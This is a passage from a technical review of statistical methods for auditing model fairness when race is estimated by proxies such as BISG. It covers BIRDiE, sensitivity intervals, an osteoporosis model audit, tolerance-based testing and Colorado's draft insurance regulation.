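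The idea came from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), a study by several of the same researchers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the study combined BISG probabilities with voter registrations that gave the race of some taxpayers. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 times (weighted estimate) to 4.7 times (regression) the rate of other taxpayers, although race played no direct part in choosing whom to audit. The disparity came mainly from a difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

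The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity. An audit rate, like a selection rate, is easier to handle than a false negative rate because the proxy only has to be calibrated for taxpayers as a whole.

### Surname as a source of a single answer

The regression estimate is exactly right if, within each group, the proxy probability is unrelated to being missed. This is implausible when the proxy includes address, because neighbourhoods differ in income, health care and much else. McCartan and colleagues apply the assumption to surname alone, requiring it to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), uses surname as an instrumental variable, meaning one that carries information about race but is otherwise unrelated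 to the outcome.

For people with surname $s$ in area $g$, the assumption implies

$$P(Y\mid g,s)=\sum_r P(Y\mid r,g)\,P(r\mid g,s)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome the auditor is studying. The left side comes from the audit data and $P(r\mid g,s)$ comes from BISG. The only unknowns are the outcome rates for each race in the area, $P(Y\mid r,g)$, which are the same for every surname. Each surname adds an equation, so an area with more surnames than racial groups usually has enough equations to determine the rates.

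Suppose the two proxy values in the medical example belong to two surnames in one neighbourhood. If $x$ is the false negative rate of group $a$ and $y$ is the rate of everyone else, then

$$0.80x+0.20y=0.500,\qquad 0.05x+0.95y=0.222$$

The solution is $x=57.4\%$ and $y=20.4\%$, a disparity of 37.0 points, the same as the regression estimate. In the sensitivity analysis, the assumption implies a single pair of errors, $\epsilon=-0.098$ and $\epsilon'=+0.042$. The first is well outside the range of ±0.05 used in the previous section, so an auditor cannot accept both this assumption and that range.

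Solving the equations by least squares can produce impossible rates, such as 110%, when an area has few people. BIRDiE avoids this with a Bayesian model, which can also use data from other areas to estimate each area's rates. For large datasets, the computation starts with provisional outcome rates for each race and uses each person's outcome to update their race probabilities. It then recalculates the rates from the updated probabilities and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. In the example, a patient whose race probability starts at 80% ends up at 92% if the audited model missed them and at 68% if it caught them. Applying the weighted estimator to these updated probabilities gives the BIRDiE estimate.

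McCartan and colleagues describe how to extend the method to error rates. The auditor can treat the combinations of true outcome and prediction as a single outcome with four values, estimate how often each occurs in every group, and calculate the false negative rate from these estimates. Surname must then be unrelated to this combined outcome, given race, address and the other characteristics. In exchange, the BISG probabilities only have to be right for residents as a whole, not for patients in particular, which removes a difficulty that affects both the bracket and the weighted estimator. But the extension was validated on party registration among people who did and did not vote, not on the errors of a prediction model.

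### When surname matters after all

The assumption fails if someone acts on the name itself, as when a loan officer treats applicants with foreign-sounding names differently or a political campaign uses surnames to decide whom to contact. The weighted estimator allows surname to affect the outcome directly, but it assumes that outcomes do not differ by race among people with the same name and address. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within an area, the weighted and least-squares estimates agree only if the proxy separates the groups perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no disparity. The auditor therefore has to decide which assumption is more believable.

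Broad racial categories can also make the assumption fail. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese origin, whose surnames, incomes and places of residence differ. If a health model makes more mistakes for one of these populations, surname will predict its mistakes even among Asian patients in the same neighbourhood. First names are even riskier because parents' choices can reflect social class.

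To check for this problem, an auditor can sort surnames into finer ethnic groups, such as Japanese or Irish, and add these groups to the model as another characteristic. If the estimates barely change, differences between those groups are probably not causing much bias. This check does not detect name-based discrimination within an ethnic group.

The main evidence for BIRDiE comes from the North Carolina voter file, where the weighted estimate captured less than half of the 54.6-point gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration. McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to the same BISG probabilities and estimated a gap of 48.5 points. That estimate was still 6.1 points too small, but it removed 80% of the weighted estimate's error.

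In the 2023 version of the study, BIRDiE was much more accurate than weights or labels for Black and White voters, but the methods performed about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. More precise addresses helped little.

Sampling error can't explain the remaining 6.1 points, because the sample was so large. McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that in large samples even small violations of the assumptions matter more than the model's estimated uncertainty. An auditor who reported only BIRDiE's estimate and a confidence interval would greatly understate the uncertainty.

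### A frequentist version for credit approvals

Fisher and colleagues, from the company Stratyfy, propose a simpler estimator for lenders. It regresses each loan decision on the applicant's full set of race probabilities, without an intercept, so that the coefficients are the approval rates of the groups:

$$\hat\beta=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Y$$

Each row of the matrix $\Phi$ holds one applicant's probabilities, and $Y$ lists the decisions. The researchers also give a maximum-likelihood version, which chooses the approval rates between 0 and 1 that make the observed decisions most probable. Neither version needs the prior distributions that a Bayesian model requires.

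The simplicity comes from a stronger assumption that, given an applicant's race, approval is unrelated to everything the proxy uses, which for BISG includes address. Fisher and colleagues report that a 2021 simulation by Pace found a similar regression unbiased when a fee depended directly on race, but materially biased when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's median income. Real lenders' decisions often depend on things that vary between neighbourhoods.

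Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the race probabilities from surname alone, without address. Approval then only has to be unrelated to surname among people of the same race. The estimate is noisier, though, because the regression relies on differences between people's race probabilities, and many surnames are common in more than one group.

They also adjust the starting probabilities for income, because people who apply for loans are not a random sample of residents. On the partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data described earlier, the new method reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. This comparison changes both the estimator and the starting probabilities, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The public mortgage files don't include surnames, so the test also can't show whether real surnames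 are unrelated to approval once race is given.

The researchers ran further simulations with five racial groups and up to 50,000 applications. When the assumptions held, their estimates approached the true approval rates as the sample grew, while the errors of the weighted and label-based estimates levelled off above zero. These simulations confirm the theory but are not evidence that the assumptions hold in lending.

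### Faulty group labels in a causal framework

All the methods so far treat the recorded outcome as correct, but in health care a patient who rarely sees a doctor can have an undiagnosed condition. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) covers faulty outcomes and data that leave some people out. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and sets a limit on how severe each suspected problem can be, such as the proportion of outcomes that are wrong. An optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness metric that fit the data, the graph and the limits. Across 14 standard datasets, even small problems could undermine the usual fairness measures.

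Their analysis takes group labels as given. To account for errors in them, an auditor would have to add the true group to the graph as a hidden variable, treat the proxy as an imperfect record of it, and sort the proxy probabilities into a manageable number of bands. The auditor would also have to set limits on the proxy's error and decide whether that error may differ between people the model missed and people it caught. If it may, the limits play the same role as the assumed ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, and someone still has to choose them. The advantage would be a single range that accounts for both wrong group labels and wrong diagnoses.

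### What each method requires and returns

| Method | What it requires | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked range | Limits on $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ | Plausible-mean and sensitivity intervals |
| Bound from the group's share | The true share $p$, and a miscount among the missed no larger than the total miscount | The largest possible bias, in either direction |
| Weighted and regression estimates | A proxy calibrated within the metric's denominator, two covariances with the same sign, and a labelled sample to check them | A lower and an upper limit on the disparity |
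| BIRDiE | Accurate BISG probabilities, and outcomes unrelated to surname given race, address and other characteristics | One estimate for each group |
| Regression on surname-only probabilities | Race probabilities that fit the applicants, and approval unrelated to surname given race | One approval rate for each group |
| Causal framework, extended to group labels | A causal graph with the true group as a hidden variable, and limits on each type of error | The lowest and highest possible values of the metric |

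## Do the intervals contain the truth in tests, and what did they show in a real audit?

An auditor who sets ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ by hand needs to know roughly how wide to make them. Wastvedt and colleagues looked for guidance in simulated data, where the true groups are known. They then applied their method to a model that predicts osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones.

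### How the simulations work

Each simulated person has a background variable $Z$, which stands for the information behind the proxy, three other characteristics $X_1$ to $X_3$, a group $A$ and an outcome $Y$. The probability of the outcome is

$$P(Y=1)=\mathrm{expit}(-0.2+Z+X_1+X_2+X_3+\beta_1A)$$

where expit turns log-odds into a probability. The probability of belonging to group 1 is $\mathrm{expit}(Q_1)$ and the proxy probability is $\pi=\mathrm{expit}(Q_2)$. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are normal variables with means $Z$ and $Z+\beta_2$, variance 20 and covariance $\beta_3$. About 47% of people belong to group 1. The researchers fitted a model to training data, flagged everyone with a predicted probability above 50%, and studied the false negative rate of group 1 in separate test data.

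| Factor | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of group on the outcome beyond the proxy information | 0.25 |
| $\beta_2$ | Shift in the proxy's average probability | 0 |
| $\beta_3$ | How closely the proxy follows the true membership probability | 20, the maximum |

At the default values of $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$, $\pi$ equals the probability the simulation uses to assign each person's group, so the proxy is calibrated. It is also very informative, because nearly two-thirds of people have a $\pi$ below 10% or above 90%. At $\beta_3=0$, the proxy is little better than chance. The researchers varied $\beta_1$ from −0.5 to 0.5, and at 0.5 group membership multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.65.

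To see which settings are realistic, they used 7,007,871 HealthCare.gov enrolments from 2022 with self-reported race. From a random sample of 10,000, they calculated BISG's AUC for each group and the gap between the group's average BISG probability and its true share. They marked the range of these values on their charts.

The sample is small for this purpose, since only about 70 people in it (0.7%) were American Indian or Alaska Native. Chance alone could make the average probability for that group differ from the group's share of the sample by more than a fifth of that share. Using all seven million records would have made this noise negligible.

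### Sampling error was usually larger than the bias

The first test used samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people from a population of 50,000 and repeated each setting 100 times. As expected, larger samples reduced only the sampling error, and stronger dependence between group and outcome increased only the bias. At a sample size of 2,000, the sampling error was larger than the bias except when the dependence was strong.

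Wastvedt and colleagues conclude that proxy bias may be the lesser concern when samples are limited, and cite their own case study as an example. That is reasonable for the study's smallest group but not for its largest. The study has 100,000 test records, so its sampling error would be about a seventh of that in a sample of 2,000, for a group that makes up the same share of the records.

### When ±0.03 was wide enough

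The second test compared several ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$. The narrowest contained the bias when dependence was moderate, but stronger dependence required a wider range, such as ±0.03. Errors in the proxy itself mattered more, and the range had to widen as $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ moved further from its default. Since BISG is accurate for large groups, the researchers expect its users to mostly need the narrower ranges.

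The simulation's settings explain why ±0.03 was enough for the strongest dependence. At $\beta_1=0.5$, the proxy understates the group's share of people with the outcome by about 1.6 points on average, and by more among the people the model misses. A less informative proxy or a larger group effect would produce larger errors. For instance, the 54.6-point racial gap in party registration among North Carolina voters implies an odds ratio of at least 11, although neighbourhood accounts for part of the gap. The earlier calculation for those voters gave an $\epsilon$ of about −0.14.

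The tests of dependence also omit the most damaging combination, errors of opposite signs. In the simulation, group membership changes the chance of having the outcome but does not directly change the chance that the model makes a mistake. If $\beta_1$ is positive, members are more likely to have the outcome than non-members with the same proxy probability, whether or not the model flags them. The proxy therefore understates the group in both cells, and the two errors partly cancel.

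These tests compare the average range of estimated bias with the average observed bias over 100 repetitions. They also don't measure coverage, which is how often a sensitivity interval contains the true rate, and 100 repetitions would be too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 91% reliably. Therefore, only the mathematical proof supports the claim of at least 95% coverage.

### The bound held, but was not always tight

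The third test examined the bound that uses the group's share instead of ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$. This bound contained the average absolute bias in every setting. It was loose when dependence was strong and tightened as the proxy's AUC rose. It was too wide to be useful once $|\beta_2|$ exceeded about 0.5.

The bound assumes that the proxy's miscount among the missed is no larger than its total miscount. This assumption held for every value of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ tested, as it must when both errors have the same sign. It failed for a few values of $\beta_2$, but the bound still contained the bias. These were probably the values where the shift in the proxy offset the understatement caused by $\beta_1$, so the total was nearly right but the cells were not.

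Wastvedt and colleagues report that the bound is close to the true bias for realistic values of $\beta_2$. This is hard to rely on because $\beta_2$ is a shift in log-odds, but they calculate its real-world values as differences between proportions. In the simulation, a shift of 0.5 raises the average probability from about 47% to 51%, so a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a $\beta_2$ of about 0.12. If the charts mark that difference at 0.01, without converting it, the realistic range looks about twelve times narrower than it is.

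Group size matters too, because the bound depends on the relative error in the group's share. A shift of 0.5 is an error of about 9% for the simulated group. In *Imputation of Race and Ethnicity in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment Data*, the source of the HealthCare.gov data, Sorbero, Euller and colleagues (2022) report that unadjusted BIFSG estimated the Black share of enrollees at 12.22%, when 10.85% had reported being Black. The difference of 1.4 points is 13% of the self-reported share. If the same relative error applied to patients and the weighted false negative rate were 30%, the bound would be about 16 points.

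### The osteoporosis audit

In the case study, Wastvedt and colleagues audited their own version of SCORE (Simple Calculated Osteoporosis Risk Estimation), a tool that helps doctors decide which women to send for a bone density scan. They built this version from the insurance claims of women enrolled in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, from July 2016 to December 2017.

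The outcome was an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture. The researchers excluded women whose fracture came after the diagnosis. Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, with age, body mass index, obesity, rheumatoid arthritis, oestrogen use and the number of fracture claims as inputs. They chose the cut point by expected utility, which weighs correct positive predictions against correct negative ones.

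They then estimated false positive and false negative rates on 100,000 test records, using BISG and a modified BIFSG as proxies. They tried five levels of proxy error. Two came from the differences between average probabilities and true shares in the HealthCare.gov data, one for each proxy. The other three assumed a relative error of 5%, 10% or 20% for every group.

For each level, the researchers considered two cases. In the first, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's errors, which in terms of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ means misstating a group by the same fraction in both cells. In the second, the errors are perfectly correlated, which means misstating the group in opposite directions in the two cells. The medical example shows how much the difference between the cases matters for a weighted false negative rate of 46.2%.

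| Error, as a share of the average probability | Same direction in both cells | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.2% | 43.7–48.7% |
| 10% | 46.2% | 41.2–51.2% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 36.4–56.3% |

The audit's results follow the same pattern. With uncorrelated errors, some differences between the groups' false positive rates remained even at high levels of error. With correlated errors, the intervals widened, and at 20% error the intervals for all four groups overlapped. Errors of 20% in opposite directions can hide a big difference. For example, a group with an estimated false positive rate of 10% could have a true rate as high as 14.3%, and a group with an estimated rate of 20% could have a true rate as low as 14.3%.

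At the error level taken from BIFSG, bias was small in either case. Expected utility was highest for Black and Hispanic women and lower for White and American Indian or Alaska Native women. Low false positive rates accounted for most of the result for Hispanic women, and low false negative rates accounted for more of the result for Black women. Large correlated errors could shrink these differences.

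The researchers started with six groups but excluded Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because they found no accurate osteoporosis rates for them. They needed those rates to estimate each group's share of patients, the quantity $p$ in the bias formula. They could have kept both groups by calculating $p$ from the assumed errors. Although BISG identifies Asian American and Pacific Islander women well, the researchers excluded them while keeping American Indian and Alaska Native women, for whom its AUC is 0.61. Sorbero and colleagues recommend against using modified BIFSG to draw conclusions about American Indian and Alaska Native women.

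### Is the proxy's error unrelated to osteoporosis?

Wastvedt and colleagues apply the same proxy errors to women with and without osteoporosis. They argue that the disease has no obvious connection with having a name uncommon in one's racial group or being in the minority in one's neighbourhood.

Even if this is true, it does not justify the assumption. Suppose the proxy gives each of 10,000 women a 20% probability of belonging to a group, and 2,000 of them do belong. Suppose also that 10% of members and 15% of non-members have the disease, regardless of name or address. The group then accounts for 200 of the 1,400 patients, or 14.3%, but the proxy estimate is still 20%. That is 5.7 points too high, an error equal to 40% of the true share and twice the largest relative error in the audit. The difference in disease rates is enough to cause this error, and the researchers look up a separate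 osteoporosis rate for each group.

The effect on the false negative rate may still be small. If the model in this example misses members and non-members equally often, the proxy overstates the group's share by 5.7 points in both cells and the errors cancel. The false positive rate is less vulnerable to this error because the group's true share of the 8,600 women without the disease is 20.9%, close to the proxy's 20%. The example therefore casts more doubt on the argument for the chosen error levels than on the estimated rates.

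A second difficulty is that the outcome is a diagnosis in the insurance claims, not the disease. The physicians' magazine I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 55,191 Medicare patients with a first major fracture, of whom only 9.7% had an osteoporosis diagnosis. Many fractures in older people have other causes, but the low percentage suggests that claims miss many cases of osteoporosis.

Access to testing also differs by race. Mass General Research Institute's *More Action is Needed to Reduce Disparities in Osteoporosis Screening* (2022) cites claims data on 1.6 million women showing that Black women were the least likely to be screened, even after adjusting for socioeconomic status, insurance, other illnesses, health care use and geographic area. HealthDay's *2005 to 2023 Saw Decrease in DXA Testing for Osteoporosis Screening* reports that, among Medicare beneficiaries, the adjusted odds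 of a bone density scan fell by 35.3% for Hispanic people between 2005 and 2023, the largest percentage decrease for any group.

The adjustment for geographic area matters because Chen and colleagues traced the weighted estimator's bias to differences between racial groups within the same location. If Black women are tested less often than their neighbours, they probably receive fewer diagnoses for the same amount of disease, and a proxy based on address will overstate their share of diagnosed patients.

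Neighbourhood could also cause error in the opposite direction. Chalavadi and colleagues say BISG's misclassification is correlated with socioeconomic status. If the proxy gives low probabilities to Black women in affluent, mostly White areas, and those women can get a scan more easily, it will understate the Black share of diagnosed patients. The audit's estimates may still be right, but together these two effects make it unsafe to assume that proxy error and recorded osteoporosis are unrelated.

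Missed diagnoses can distort the audit even if the proxy is perfect, because a woman with undiagnosed osteoporosis counts as a false positive when the model correctly flags her. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women in a group have the disease, and the model flags 70 of them and 90 of the other 900. The true false positive rate is 10%. If doctors diagnose 90 of the 100, and their diagnoses are unrelated to the model's predictions, the measured rate is 10.7%. If they diagnose only 60, it is 12.6%. The measured rates of two groups could differ by about two points solely because of differences in testing, and no range for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ would account for this.

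The estimate of $p$ has a related problem. The published rates describe osteoporosis among all women aged 65 and over, but the false negative rate is calculated only over women with a recorded diagnosis after a fracture. Suppose a group has 10% of all true cases, and doctors diagnose its members half as often as other patients. Its share of recorded cases is then 5.3%. Because the bias formula divides by $p$, using 10% instead of 5.3% would make the estimated bias about half as large as it should be.

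### Error levels taken from a matching total

We can infer little about errors within the cells from the small bias at the BIFSG level. Sorbero and colleagues adjusted their probabilities to reproduce the racial mix that enrollees had reported, so the averages match by design. The next table shows that the averages do not match for Black enrollees within some ages and regions. It covers enrollments from 2015 to 2022 with self-reported race.

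| Enrollees | Reported Black | Average BIFSG probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before adjustment | 10.85% | 12.22% | +13% |
| All, after adjustment | 10.85% | 10.85% | 0% |
| Under 18 | 5.78% | 8.21% | +42% |
| 65 and over | 10.92% | 9.72% | −11% |
| New England | 0.74% | 2.10% | +182% |
| South Atlantic | 16.12% | 15.52% | −4% |

Dividing people by diagnosis and prediction could reveal errors in the same way as dividing them by age or region. The age difference also affects the audit directly. Most people on Medicare are 65 or older, but only about 1% of these HealthCare.gov enrolments were for people that age. Those older enrollees were also unusual, since 62% were Hispanic, Asian American or Pacific Islander.

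The perfectly correlated case does not solve this problem, although Wastvedt and colleagues call it the worst case. It keeps the size of the error fixed, so an error close to zero stays close to zero whatever its direction. A real worst case would allow large, opposite errors in the two cells even when the total is right, as can happen in the medical example.

### No direct validation so far

Nobody observed the true race of the women in the osteoporosis audit, so the audit illustrates the method but cannot show whether the intervals contain the true rates. Comparing the intervals with estimates from a stronger proxy would have been a partial check. Sorbero and colleagues cite one such proxy, a version of BISG that uses Medicare's own imperfect race data. Its AUC is 0.99 for Black beneficiaries and at least 0.95 for White, Hispanic, and Asian American or Pacific Islander beneficiaries.

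The HealthCare.gov records would allow a more direct test, because millions of them contain both self-reported race and the information needed for a proxy. Researchers could train a model to predict something in those records, such as which level of plan a person chooses, and calculate $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ for the model's mistakes. They could then draw many samples and count how often the interval from each assumed range contains the true rate.

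The result would apply most safely to people who report their race. Sorbero and colleagues estimate that people who did not report it were more likely to be Black (15.7% versus 10.9%) and Hispanic (26.1% versus 17.9%) than those who did. This limitation is growing, and by 2024 more than half of the people who chose a HealthCare.gov plan had no race or ethnicity on record, according to ASPE (2024), the planning and evaluation office of the US health department.

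No later application or replication of the method has turned up among preprints from 2025 and 2026, though medical journals may contain one. In related work, Osoba and colleagues use BISG probabilities in LinkedIn's regular fairness measurements and acknowledge that errors in those probabilities can affect the estimated disparities. Xin and colleagues call for audit methods that model or correct proxy errors linked to geography and socioeconomic conditions. In its uncorrelated case, the osteoporosis audit assumes that such errors are absent.

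## When does an interval support a conclusion, and what should an auditor report?

In the version of the medical example with proxy probabilities of 80% and 5%, assumed errors of up to 5 points in each cell give a sensitivity interval for the disparity of 5.5 to 40.1 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero, so an auditor who accepts that range of errors can conclude that the model misses members of group $a$ more often than other patients. Whether the disparity is unacceptable depends on the hospital's tolerance. The whole interval is above a tolerance of 5 points, but part of it is below a tolerance of 10.

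If the interval contains zero, the auditor can't determine the direction of the disparity or conclude that the model treats the groups equally. To show that the disparity is within a 5-point tolerance, the auditor would need an interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

### Testing against a tolerance

Most fairness tests ask whether a disparity is exactly zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether it exceeds a tolerance $\tau$ that the auditor has fixed in advance:

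$$H_0:\ 0\le D\le\tau\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ D>\tau$$

$D$ is the disparity in the harmful direction, measured from a reference value such as the overall rate. For each candidate value $d$, let $L(d)$ be the highest likelihood that any reweighting of the observed data can reach if the disparity equals $d$. The test statistic is

$$T=-2\log\frac{\max_{0\le d\le\tau}L(d)}{\max_{d\ge0}L(d)}$$

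$T$ is zero when the best-fitting estimate of the disparity is within the tolerance $\tau$, and it grows as the estimate rises above $\tau$. If the true disparity is exactly $\tau$, the estimate falls below $\tau$ about half the time, so $T$ is zero about half the time. The auditor can therefore use the 10% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, 2.71, and still wrongly declare a violation only 5% of the time. In large samples, this means declaring a violation when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above $\tau$.

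The same calculation gives a lower confidence bound for the disparity. A bound above $\tau$ certifies a violation. A bound between zero and $\tau$ supports the conclusion that a disparity exists, but not that it is a violation. A bound of zero supports neither conclusion.

Tang and colleagues distinguish this certification from screening, where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm. With their simulation settings, their most sensitive screening test flags 12.6% of groups whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance and 5% of groups well within it. Those 5% are essentially random, because they come from comparing two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the disparity. A screening alert is a reason to investigate further, and Tang and colleagues warn against reading it as a formal finding.

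Both procedures treat each person's group as known. With a proxy, the auditor can use the lowest confidence bound over the assumed range of errors. In the example, with errors within ±5 points, that bound is 10.4 − 1.645 × 2.5, or 6.3 points. It is higher than the 5.5 above because a one-sided test uses a smaller multiplier. For screening, the auditor could flag every group whose interval extends above the tolerance, although with a weak proxy this would flag nearly all small groups.

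Tang and colleagues also show how to limit the proportion of false declarations when an auditor tests several groups at once. Their proof requires that the groups share no members. The weighted estimator counts each person partly towards every group, so an auditor who uses it can't rely on that proof.

### How much error would overturn the finding

The auditor can also work backwards and ask how large the proxy's errors must be to remove the disparity. The line of equal rates on the earlier contour plot gives the answer for the example: $\epsilon-\epsilon'$ must be 0.20, so that the group has the same share of the missed as of the caught. To see why equal rates require equal shares, let $s$ be group $a$'s true share of the missed patients, $s'$ its true share of the caught patients, and $p$ its share of both together. The false negative rate is $\nu s/p$ for the group and $\nu(1-s)/(1-p)$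 for everyone else. Setting the two equal gives

$$s(1-p)=(1-s)p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=p$$

Since $p$ is a weighted average of $s$ and $s'$, it can equal $s$ only if $s'$ also equals $s$. If the errors are equal in size and opposite in direction, the proxy must overstate the group's share by 10 points among the missed and understate it by 10 points among the caught. The group then has 90 missed and 210 caught members.

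The overturning value depends on what the auditor knows or assumes. If only one cell contains an error, that error must be 20 points to overturn the conclusion. If the errors are percentages of the average probabilities, they must be 33%, compared with at most 20% in the osteoporosis audit. If the auditor knows that the group has 260 members, the ±10 solution is impossible because it implies 300 members. The errors would have to be +14 points among the missed and −6 among the caught, which moves 42 members from one cell to the other. If the proxy is calibrated among patients, no possible error removes the disparity in this version of the example, because the limits calculated earlier exclude zero.

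A claim is easier to overturn if it is stronger or has to allow for sampling error. For 1,000 patients, the table shows how large errors in opposite directions can be, in points, before they overturn each claim.

| Claim about group $a$ | Ignoring sampling error | With 95% sampling limits |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is higher | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Its rate is more than 5 points higher | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Its rate is more than 10 points higher | 5.2 | 2.9 |

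Errors of 10 points are possible, since the calculation for party registration in North Carolina gave errors about that large. But those errors were in the direction that makes a weighted estimate too small. If the proxy is right about the group's total, only an error in the opposite, less usual direction could overturn the finding here. The model would have to miss members less often than it misses other patients with similar names and addresses.

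A finding of no disparity needs the same check. Suppose the average proxy probability were 26% in both cells, giving an estimated disparity of zero. If the proxy understated the group by only 2.2 points among the missed and overstated it by 2.2 points among the caught, the true disparity would be 5 points. An auditor who clears a model should publish the size of the proxy error that would produce such a disparity, because readers may otherwise assume that a finding of no disparity is more secure than a finding of disparity.

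### Choosing the range to get the answer

A hospital that wants to avoid an adverse finding could assume large errors, and a critic who wants one could assume small errors. With a tolerance of 10 points, the same data can support any of the three readings:

| Assumed errors (points) | Plausible-mean interval for the disparity | Sensitivity interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 17.1 to 26.7 | 12.1 to 32.1 | Beyond the tolerance |
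| ±5 | 10.4 to 34.5 | 5.5 to 40.1 | Above zero, but perhaps within the tolerance |
| ±8 | 4.1 to 43.0 | −0.8 to 48.8 | Unsettled |

This is a serious objection, since the auditor cannot tell from the data which row is right. Fixing the range before calculating any error rates prevents the auditor from adjusting it until the answer changes. The auditor could still choose a very wide range at the outset, so they should also justify it with a reason that outsiders can check. They should fix and justify the tolerance in the same way, because raising it from 5 to 10 points changes the reading in the middle row.

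Publishing several rows makes a badly chosen range less harmful, because readers can use the row they find credible. The overturning value doesn't depend on a range at all. An auditor could still describe the same finding as robust to errors of 10 points or of 33%, and so should choose the scale beforehand. The two sides then disagree about whether the proxy could plausibly be that wrong in that direction, which a survey can help answer.

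### What a few hundred self-reports add

If some patients report their own group, the auditor can estimate $\epsilon$ from the missed patients who answer and $\epsilon'$ from the caught patients who answer. The auditor can then correct the disparity by subtracting these estimates from the proxy's averages over all 1,000 patients, without picking a range by hand.

In the example, answers from 300 randomly chosen patients would give a margin of about ±9.6 points, including the sampling error in the test data. If the survey found no average error in either cell, the interval for the disparity would be 12.2 to 31.4 points, much narrower than the 5.5 to 40.1 from assuming errors of ±5. With only 100 answers, the margin would be about ±15 points, still slightly narrower than under that assumption. Using the proxy still narrows the interval, because the 300 answers alone would give a margin of ±12.4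 points.

For a fixed number of answers, the margin is smallest when the numbers from the missed ($n$) and the caught ($n'$) satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n'}=\frac{|\partial D/\partial\epsilon|\;\sigma}{|\partial D/\partial\epsilon'|\;\sigma'}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations of one person's proxy error in each cell. In the example, a one-point error changes the disparity by 0.93 points if it is among the missed and by 1.47 points if it is among the caught. The standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.26. The best split of 300 answers is therefore about 129 from the missed and 171 from the caught. A random sample would contain about 90 and 210, and the better split reduces the margin only from 9.6 to 9.3 points.

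Allocation matters much more when the model makes few mistakes. If it missed 5% of patients, with the same proxy probabilities in each cell, a random sample of 300 would include only 15 missed patients. The survey's own margin would be ±4.7 points, and the best split would halve it to ±2.4. Taking half the answers from each cell is almost as good as the best split in both cases and requires no calculation.

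Within each cell, the auditor can survey more people with proxy probabilities near 50%, whose membership is most uncertain, and weight the answers to match the cell. The survey still needs people with low probabilities, because the model may have missed all or none of the 36 members among them.

Non-response distorts the estimated disparity less if it follows the same pattern in both cells. Suppose the proxy is exactly right, and that 30% of members and 40% of non-members answer. The survey then understates the group's share of both cells, but the estimated disparity changes only from 21.8 to 22.2 points. If instead only the missed members answer at 30% and everyone else answers at 40%, the estimate falls to 15.4 points. The auditor should therefore compare response rates between the missed and the caught, and within each cell between people with high and low proxy probabilities.

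Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for self-selection in LinkedIn's voluntary self-reports using propensity scores, which weight respondents according to how likely similar people were to answer. The results had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate, and each AI system would have needed its own adjustment. Where an institution such as an insurer shouldn't hold the answers itself, Xin and colleagues point to trusted third parties that could link the data without disclosing anyone's group to it.

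### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Colorado has gone furthest in prescribing a test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises SB21-169, which prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from September 2023, would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG every year. They would then compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for White applicants, with optional controls such as age and tobacco use. A difference would require further testing only if its p-value is below 0.05 and it is at least 5 percentage points for approval rates or 5% for premiums.

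The draft thus sets a tolerance, but it compares the estimate itself with that tolerance rather than a lower confidence bound. If an insurer's true gap were exactly 5 points, its estimate would cross the threshold about half the time, however much data it had and even with perfect records of race. Proxy error makes the threshold even less reliable. In the earlier example of mislabelling within one area, the measured gap was 70% of the true one. At that ratio, a true gap of 7 points would be measured as 4.9 and require no further testing.

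The draft enters estimated race into the regression as separate yes-or-no variables, but gives no method for converting BIFSG's probabilities into them. Insurers would report the number of applications, the reasons for any exclusions, the estimated racial mix and the differences in approval rates. They would not have to report the proxy's accuracy or bounds on its error. In the follow-up test, insurers would refit the model with race added and check whether the coefficient of any outside data source changes. A source would count as unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient changed by any amount.

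In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative. According to Xin and colleagues, it would allow BISG and other approved methods, give insurers more choice of control variables, and test for disparities that remain after controlling for the model's own output. A model that gave one group unjustifiably poor scores could pass such a test, because the test would control for the same scores that contain the disparity.

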